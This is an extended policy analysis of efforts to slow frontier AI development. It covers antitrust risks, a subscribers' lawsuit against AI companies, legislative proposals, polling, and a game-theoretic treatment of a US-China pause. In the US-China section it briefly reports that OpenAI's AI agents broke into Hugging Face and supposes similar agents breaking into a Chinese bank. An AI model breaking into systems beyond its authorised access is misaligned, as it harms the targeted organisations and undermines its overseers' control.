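Even if AI companies could check each other's compliance, an agreement to slow down might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and companies that agree to improve their products more slowly are agreeing to compete less. The Justice Department can sue or prosecute them, and customers who lose money as a result can sue for three times their losses.

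### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Almost every business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the act as banning only unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices, sharing out customers and limiting output, are illegal per se, or automatically. The companies cannot defend them by showing that their prices were fair or their motives good. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under what lawyers call the rule of reason:

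1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

A pact to slow AI could fall into either category. An agreement to cap how much any model may improve each year looks much like a limit on output, while an agreement that every new model must pass the same security test looks more like an ordinary industry standard, even if the test causes some delays. Judges also hesitate to condemn unfamiliar arrangements automatically, and a pact to slow research for safety would be unfamiliar.

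Even under the rule of reason, companies cannot argue that the public is safer with less competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers made this argument in the 1970s to defend its code of ethics, which forbade members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society said that bidding on price would tempt engineers to cut corners and design dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether bidding was dangerous. The justices reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, and that only Congress could make an exception for dangerous products.

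Safety can still help a defence if it makes competition work better. AI companies could argue that a shared test lets customers compare models, or that more people will buy AI they trust. It would be harder to argue that the race itself is dangerous, which is the reason for pacing, because that is nearly the same as the engineers' argument.

A 1969 case shows how cooperation on safety can go wrong. The Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers had agreed to share patents on pollution-control devices for free, which could have made cars cleaner sooner. But the government alleged that they had also agreed on when to install the devices, so that no company would pressure the others by moving first. The defendants settled within the year without admitting guilt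 and promised not to restrain each other's work on pollution control.

The case is not an argument against pacing, because the carmakers allegedly delayed a safety feature, while AI companies would delay the dangerous product itself. But AI companies that adopted a common monitoring standard could be tempted to agree not to exceed it.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests entirely on section 1 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They seek triple damages and a court order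 against the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the same-day replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that they rely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives have met regularly since July, and they cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

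The plaintiffs argue that an exchange between Amodei and Altman shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

The claimed harm is unusual because no price has gone up. The plaintiffs argue that a subscription includes ongoing improvements, so subscribers who pay the same price for slower progress are overpaying. In a made-up example, if slower progress makes a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less each month, 10 million subscribers lose $240 million a year, and triple damages come to $720 million.

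This loss would be hard to prove. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected products, and they would have to estimate how much faster progress would have been without it. Forecasts for small steps could also weaken their claim. If a six-week pretraining delay postpones new capabilities by only two or three days, an agreement to such a delay would cause subscribers almost no loss.

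The plaintiffs also have to prove an agreement. Courts do not infer one merely because competitors say or do similar things, and none of the public replies to Amodei set a speed, a date or a penalty. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more, but companies can lawfully work together on many kinds of safety research.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, who fears that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own or asks Congress for regulation.

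By early October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded and no court had certified a class. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is on 23 December. Even if the suit fails, it could discourage cooperation, because executives now know that an essay or a supportive post can be cited in a complaint.

### Lawful ways to slow down

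Companies have several ways to reduce the legal risk:

| Route | Protection against private suits | Could it slow the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company slows down independently | Strong, if there is no agreement | Yes, for as long as each company is willing |
| Shared safety standards | Partial, since courts weigh their effects | Only if the standards are hard to meet |
| Joint lobbying | Strong | Not until the government acts |
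| Government review letter | None | Yes, if officials approve the plan |
| Government-sponsored agreement | A legal defence | Yes |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Strong, within its limits | Yes |
| Mandatory rules | Strong, since no agreement is necessary | Yes, even for unwilling companies |

Independent restraint carries the least legal risk but is the hardest to sustain. A company may slow down in the hope that others will follow, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Promising to slow down if rivals do is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can act even against an offer that nobody accepts. In 2006 it charged the advertising company Valassis with inviting a rival to collude through remarks on a public earnings call. Many companies would slow down only if others did, so they would need to make the kind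 of conditional promise that antitrust law discourages.

Companies can agree on standards for tests or incident reports if the process is open and the standards have a technical basis. But courts have reason to be suspicious. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its code. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that such conduct was not immune from antitrust law, even though many governments adopt the code.

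Competitors may jointly ask for laws, even ones that would reduce competition, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. The employees' letter of July 2026 fits well within this protection because it asked the US government to support an international effort. However, the protection does not cover a private agreement that the companies carry out while they lobby.

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. A favorable letter would reassure them about the department, but it would not stop customers from suing or bind a later administration. Politics can also influence enforcement. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. It closed the investigation a few months later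 without taking action.

The same limit applies to any waiver that an agency issues by itself, because officials cannot cancel customers' right to sue. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies an antitrust defence when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and the attorney general has approved. The government used it in 2020 to let suppliers of medical equipment cooperate during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether slowing AI would qualify as national defence, and even if it did, an unsympathetic administration would not approve the agreement.

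The present administration is unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and regulators for an exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which is far broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Huamani reported that Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

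Antitrust experts are also wary of exemptions, though for other reasons. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, such as review letters. One warned that weighing safety against competition would arguably conflict with the engineers' case and could invite companies to use any other social goal as an excuse. The same expert preferred guidance because technology might soon make an exemption passed by Congress obsolete, and agencies can change their guidance more easily. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination, and one preferred direct regulation because the developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

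Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The argument is convincing for shared tests and warnings about threats, but less so for a limit on the speed of progress, which restrains competition by design. Official guidance is also out of date. The Justice Department and the FTC last issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies are working on an update.

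### The White House accord

In mid-September President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and wondered why companies would want rules that could bankrupt them. But on 29 September he joined AI companies in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not only systems smarter than people.

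The accord now has some deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

None of these steps directly slows development. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December and start its largest training run the next day. So Meta and Nvidia had little reason to refuse them, even though their chief executives do not share Amodei's wish for a slowdown. The audits could still cause delays if they uncover a serious problem and the company decides to fix it first.

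A company that breaks its word under the voluntary accord still runs some risk, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. But the accord would not protect companies from antitrust liability if they then agreed among themselves to limit their pace. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse price fixing on the grounds that federal officials had known about and tolerated it.

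### Proposals for legislation

A law that required every frontier company to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would not need to agree on anything. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what Amodei wants such a law to contain:

| Principle | Proposed rule | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Small |
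| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models and the government can block dangerous ones | Possibly large, if it blocks a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outsiders roughly the access of an employee | None directly, but it helps to enforce the other rules |
| Speed limit | Companies may not fully automate the improvement of AI, and may have to wait before using a new model for research | Grows as AI does more of the research |
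| Pacing the frontier | The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Depends on the limit, which Amodei does not specify |

Amodei's proposals have become stricter within a few months. In June, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and proposed letting the government block a model's deployment after outside tests of four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. Amodei thought then that stronger measures might become necessary only later, if AI came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. The November principles extend the government's power to training and internal use, and add the two rules that deliberately limit speed.

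Both proposals would give officials considerable power over companies, with safeguards against abuse. The June version limits that power to the four risks, and the November version requires a defined administrative process. Without such safeguards, a government could block the models of a company it dislikes.

Existing state laws mostly require transparency. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which require developers to publish safety information and report incidents. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. The White House and some members of Congress have instead tried to override state AI laws.

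Bills about antitrust have advanced further than bills about pacing, but they are much narrower. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced an exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. Senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By mid-September, Congress had not enacted any exemption. A law on sharing threat information would help companies warn each other about attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not let them agree to slow down.

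The prospects for broader legislation will change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Any bill that has not passed by then must start again. A spokesperson for the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a public policy professor quoted by Stanton, expects the administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, another public policy professor Stanton quotes, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate. She expects Democrats to focus on national security and on AI that can break into bank and government systems. That focus could lead to a law on testing that does not limit the speed of AI development.

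### Who supports a slowdown and who opposes it

The companies that support pacing want somewhat different policies. Anthropic asks for binding limits on speed. OpenAI favours a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and, since 21 September, international technical standards under American leadership. Hassabis has proposed a standards body for the whole industry. Standards would be easier to agree on than a speed limit, but companies that meet them could continue at full speed.

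Some employees want more independence from their companies. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust involving sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak was told the problem was how he communicated with the evaluator METR. OpenAI denies that the firings had to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but whatever the reason for the firings, they could make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

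Groups that want a full stop consider all the companies' plans too weak. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Such groups need governments more than Amodei does, because companies would probably never agree among themselves to stop.

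Critics of industry self-regulation agree that competition is dangerous but do not trust the companies to fix it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but that commercial ambition comes first, and that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf expects that evaluators without government backing will either remain far worse paid than the people they check or end up working for the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

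Karpf is less convincing when he claims that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already proposed in June that the government should be able to block models, and wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But Karpf's worry about who writes the rules still applies, because Anthropic already follows several of the practices Amodei wants to make compulsory.

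*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Others fear that safety rules would entrench the leading companies. Whether they would depends on the details of the law. An audit that costs $10 million is trivial for a company that spends $50 billion a year on compute but could ruin a small one. A law could avoid this by covering only very large training runs, as California's does. A speed limit should help smaller companies catch up, unless it also applies to them. A private agreement among the leaders is more worrying, because it could preserve their lead.

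Opponents also fear that the United States would lose its lead over China. Trump and most Republicans in Congress share this concern. Amodei accepts that it is a real constraint and would combine domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips.

### The pressure of public listings

Anthropic went public on 19 November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced its pretraining delay. It raised about $81 billion and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the day, the Associated Press reported. A 1% fall from that price would cost shareholders $17.5 billion. Karpf had argued in September that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay the listing.

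Shareholders who paid such a price expect rapid growth, and if a slowdown disappoints them, executives who hold shares lose money too. Anthropic has some legal room to resist this pressure because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider its public purpose as well as profit. However, only shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose, and they may care more about growth. The listing could help with oversight, since public companies must disclose important risks to investors and can be sued for misleading them.

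A mandatory slowdown would put less pressure on any one company because investors could not move their money to a rival that was free to race, though they could still move it out of AI.

### What the public thinks

In an AP-NORC poll of US adults published on 8 October 2026, 64% said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast. AP-NORC normally uses a panel recruited from a random sample of households, which makes its polls more reliable than ones that anyone can join. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data.

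Neither result shows that people want a pause. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still prefer safety tests, job protection or no new law at all. Polls that ask about a pause directly also find majorities in favour, but the ones below predate the events of 2026:

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | More than 20,000 US adults | Support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% in favour |
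| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

YouGov first told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", which probably raised support. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions, and its poll asked about superhuman AI, not today's models. Neither poll asked what people would give up. Support might fall if the question mentioned slower medical progress or a Chinese lead, and rise if it mentioned AI agents breaking into companies.

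Votes on data centres are a sign that some people will act on their unease. On 3 November, voters opposed data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. But opponents mostly cite utility bills, water use and pollution, and Amodei sees the hostility largely as an outlet for broader economic worries. A politician who wins votes by blocking a data centre may therefore have no interest in a waiting period for frontier models.

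Policies with broad public support often fail to become law, especially when most voters care more about other issues. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to expand the checks got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. AI regulation also has well-funded opponents. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early 2026.

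The Democrats' new majorities will not remove these obstacles. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. States can act without Congress, and a state law imposing a waiting period would not require agreement between companies. But the companies could challenge it in court, and Congress could override it.

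## Prospects for an agreement between the United States and China

If the United States slows only its own AI companies, China may take the lead and build the same dangerous systems. In September, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The strength of this objection depends on the size of the American lead and how fast a rival could close it.

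### The American lead

The United States' clearest advantage is in compute. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, so the gap between the countries' total computing capacity could be smaller or larger.

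The American lead in models is much narrower. Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and the AI Futures Project puts it at 4 to 8 months. Both figures are judgements, but they roughly agree. Castillo and Chan write that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and by some measures just as capable.

China can stay this close with less compute partly because adding compute brings diminishing returns in research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as some economic models assume, a country with 7% of its rival's compute still does research about a quarter as fast. Chinese developers have also worked hard on efficiency to make up for the chips they lack, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. A follower can also copy the leader by reading its papers, studying its released models, hiring its staff or stealing its secrets.

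### How long one side can slow down alone

Copying gets slower as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. A leader that stops completely may therefore stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes this with a simple formula. If the gap in capability is G, the follower closes a share δ of it each month by copying, and its own research adds a, then it draws level after

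T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Gan takes two estimates from the AI Futures Project: the United States leads China by about six months, and China would need about twelve months to catch up. Both figures can be right only if copying initially supplies about 81% of China's progress, a share nobody has measured. If China did not copy at all, a six-month lead would give the United States only six months before China caught up.

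Gan also simulates what happens if the leader slows down while the follower races. The model starts when AI can automate programming and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that a single country developing AI at full speed would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is far above most estimates, so the differences between policies are more informative than the levels:

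| What the leader does | Risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Risk if both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Stops for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capabilities and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies backfire in the middle column because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up. This is a serious reason for caution about adopting a waiting period or a risk limit without China. The middle column is also based on the assumption that whichever country finishes first can make the other's AI harmless. Without that assumption, nothing the leader does alone makes the world reasonably safe, which is the model's best argument for an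 agreement.

### Rival plans

The main proposals differ in how much they would stop and how soon:

| Plan | What stops | When | For whom | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Frontier development, once AI matches top human experts | Agreement in 2029, pause in 2035, restart in 2040 | The United States and China | Declared compute, chip counts, training only in audited clusters, open research |
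| Draft treaty (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | On signing, until development is safe | A coalition led by the United States and China | Chip tracking, inspections, bans on research |
| Amodei's plan | Nothing completely, but progress slows | Now among democracies, later with China | Democracies first | Evaluators, laws and export controls |
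| Trade bargaining (Institute for Law and AI) | Whatever the parties agree on | No fixed date | States that want the trade | Better or worse terms of trade |

Plan A leaves six years between the agreement and the pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, would start the pause much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's proposed treaty, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. People could keep using existing AI. MIRI concedes that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

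Lifland would accept either of these plans. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan B, if negotiations failed and the United States resumed development, it would also try to slow China down. Plan A's dates are a weakness if AI progresses quickly. By the group's forecasts, AI could fully automate programming before the agreement is signed, which would make secret projects harder to detect.

Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. His plan asks less of China than the other plans do and offers it less in return. He has also written that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world. Chinese officials have little reason to see a slowdown on those terms as a concession by the United States.

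The Institute for Law and AI's approach could supply the missing incentive. The 1987 Montreal Protocol shows how trade can support a treaty. Its members agreed to stop trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. The United States and China are already bargaining over trade and AI at the same meetings. In September they agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and to hold an AI dialogue. However, a government that needs the trade may hesitate to cut it off over a suspicious data centre.

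### When a mutual pause would hold

In Gan's simulation, both countries would be safer if they paused together. A two-year mutual pause with safety research lowers the risk from 80% to 7%, or from 99% to 79% if both countries must finish before the danger ends. But each country would be tempted to continue in secret.

Gan treats this as a game between a leader and a follower, each of which either pauses or advances. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full control over the future another 4, which they split equally if neither gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and advancing 0.8. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other results follow in the same way:

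| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. Monitoring can change that in four steps:

1. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery exceeds (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.
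2. The threat to restart is believable because racing (1.0) is better than waiting while the other side advances (0.6).
3. If inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, and the rival has w months to respond, the chance of timely discovery is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, mw must be at least 0.383.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. So m can be at most 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056, and w must be at least 0.383/0.056 ≈ 6.9 months.

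An agreement in this example can therefore hold only while a country has at least about seven months to discover cheating and respond. The 6.9-month figure depends entirely on the chosen values, and Gan offers no evidence for the cost of 27 or for the value of control. The useful result is that the less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

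A 32% chance of discovery deters a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but a government that cheats anyway would succeed about two times out of three. Cutting that to one in ten would take about 0.19 findings a month (2.3/12), even with a full year to respond. That rate would cost about 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth.

Greater danger does not always make a deal easier. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with the simulation's 80% risk from racing, the threat to restart is not credible at first, because the leader would rather fall behind than join such a dangerous race. After six months of safety research, a race is less dangerous and the threat becomes credible, but growing compute makes the agreement unworkable again a little over four months later.

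### Why a pause gets harder to maintain

Chips keep accumulating while training is paused, so a secret programme that starts in the second year can use far more of them than one that starts on the first day. The capability it needs to overtake the rival is the same, because the rival's best model has not changed.

Take two equal countries, and suppose that cheating becomes decisive once it achieves what a full-speed programme would have achieved in the first 12 months. Compute doubles every six months, so research speed, which grows with its square root, doubles every year. If research speed at the start of the pause is 1, the necessary work is

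(12 / ln 2) × (2 − 1) ≈ 17.3 months at the original speed.

A programme that starts d months into the pause begins at a speed of 2^(d/12). It finishes the same work in

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

After two years, that is 12 × log₂(1.25) ≈ 3.9 months. Gan also calculates the time for a follower that starts six months behind and gets most of its progress from copying:

| Start of the secret programme | Equal rivals | Follower six months behind |
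|---|---|---|
| First day of the pause | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| After one year | 7.0 months | 8.6 months |
| After two years | 3.9 months | 5.7 months |
| After five years | 0.5 months | Not calculated |

The time needed for a decisive advance falls below the critical 6.9 months after about 12 months of a pause for equal rivals and 19 months for the follower. By the end of a five-year pause like Plan A's, an equal rival could make a decisive advance in about 16 days. Plan A would also pause AI at a more advanced level than in this example, when AI speeds up research more.

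Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation with the follower from month 19 to month 32 of a three-year pause, whereas doubling it makes agreement impossible from the start. If both countries also had to do equal amounts of safety research, cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more, and it would last until month 25.

Limiting chips would help most, because the growing supply of chips causes the problem. If the two countries were equal rivals and the agreement froze their compute on the first day, a secret programme would need 17.3 months however long the pause had lasted. A five-year pause would therefore probably need limits on chip production as well as on training. Such limits would be expensive, and better algorithms could still shorten the time a secret programme needs.

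The model may also overestimate the danger from a follower. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full three years before restarting, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating then helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful, for example in a cyberattack.

### What the two governments have done

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

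Beijing's first response to the September 2026 calls for a slowdown was hostile. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. Yet Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Chinese officials can want protection from dangerous AI without wanting to slow down, especially while China is behind in AI.

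Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts joined Western colleagues in stating that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This is close to Amodei's proposed ban on full recursive self-improvement. The idea has respected advocates in China, but scientists do not set policy there.

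*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes the official rejection to geopolitics and suggests it may change if Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is plausible, since Amodei and OpenAI also became more worried after incidents with their own models. It would help if developers in both countries ran similar tests and shared the results.

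The two governments took a small step in that direction within days. Their teams discussed AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a new AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two steps, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

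A quick warning through the AI safety channel could prevent retaliation after an AI incident. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might otherwise take it for an attack by the US government. But neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

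Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover sharing test methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the meeting on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. Neither president proposed a slowdown. Of the plans above, only the safety cooperation that Amodei wants has begun.

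### Whether export controls help

US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic credits the controls with helping preserve democracies' lead in compute, though Anthropic also benefits commercially when its rivals have fewer chips. Chinese executives partly agree that the controls have had this effect. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was chip bans, not money, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

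The controls also make an agreement easier to enforce, because they slow a follower's progress in catching up. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That is too little time to respond, so a mutual pause would fail from the start. If the United States lifted the controls in exchange for China's cooperation, it could make the agreement too hard to enforce. It could reduce this risk by selling only chips with location checks or licences that expire.

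But in the same model, a larger American advantage can also shorten the agreement. If the leader would win 60% of control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement lasts 3 months instead of 19. Controls that convince China it will lose could therefore make it more willing to cheat.

Export controls may also make chips harder to count. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) cited reports of smuggling and loopholes that suggest vast quantities of advanced American AI technology have reached China. Buyers have strong reason to hide smuggled chips, which inspectors would later have to find. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects more broadly to the belief that the first country to build human-level AI wins everything. If both governments hold that belief, neither will readily give up a lead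 or accept being permanently behind.

Protecting algorithms may delay a follower longer than restricting chips would. Gan estimates that halving the speed of copying would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen it only to about 13. Better security at American companies would also give China less cause for complaint than a chip ban, but it would do little to prevent copying from published research and public models.

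### Mistrust, other states and the enforcer

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed over whether American disarmament or international controls should come first. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the Americans to disarm first, and it tested its own bomb three years later. China could object in the same way to a pause that freezes an American lead. A pause would be easier for China to accept if both countries stopped on the same day and gained something immediately, such as access to safety research or chips for monitored data centres.

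Inspectors would probably miss some small secret clusters, just as seismometers could miss small underground nuclear tests. This matters less if a hidden project needs years to become dangerous.

A pact between the United States and China would also leave out other countries. At first, most of them could not train a frontier model without chips from a few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing chips, so the United States, China and a handful of allies could restrict most newcomers. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters of chips would be enough to train such a model, and the agreement would need more members. Smaller countries might join in exchange for access to existing AI, but could reasonably resent a rule imposed by two powers.

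An enforcing body would itself be powerful. If it could license every large cluster, it could favour certain companies, suppress research it disliked or help its dominant members keep the best AI for themselves. A body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have less power, because the agency inspects nuclear sites and reports violations but leaves punishment to the UN Security Council. This arrangement would be slower, and since the United States and China can both veto Security Council action, each would have to respond to the other's cheating itself, as Gan's model assumes.
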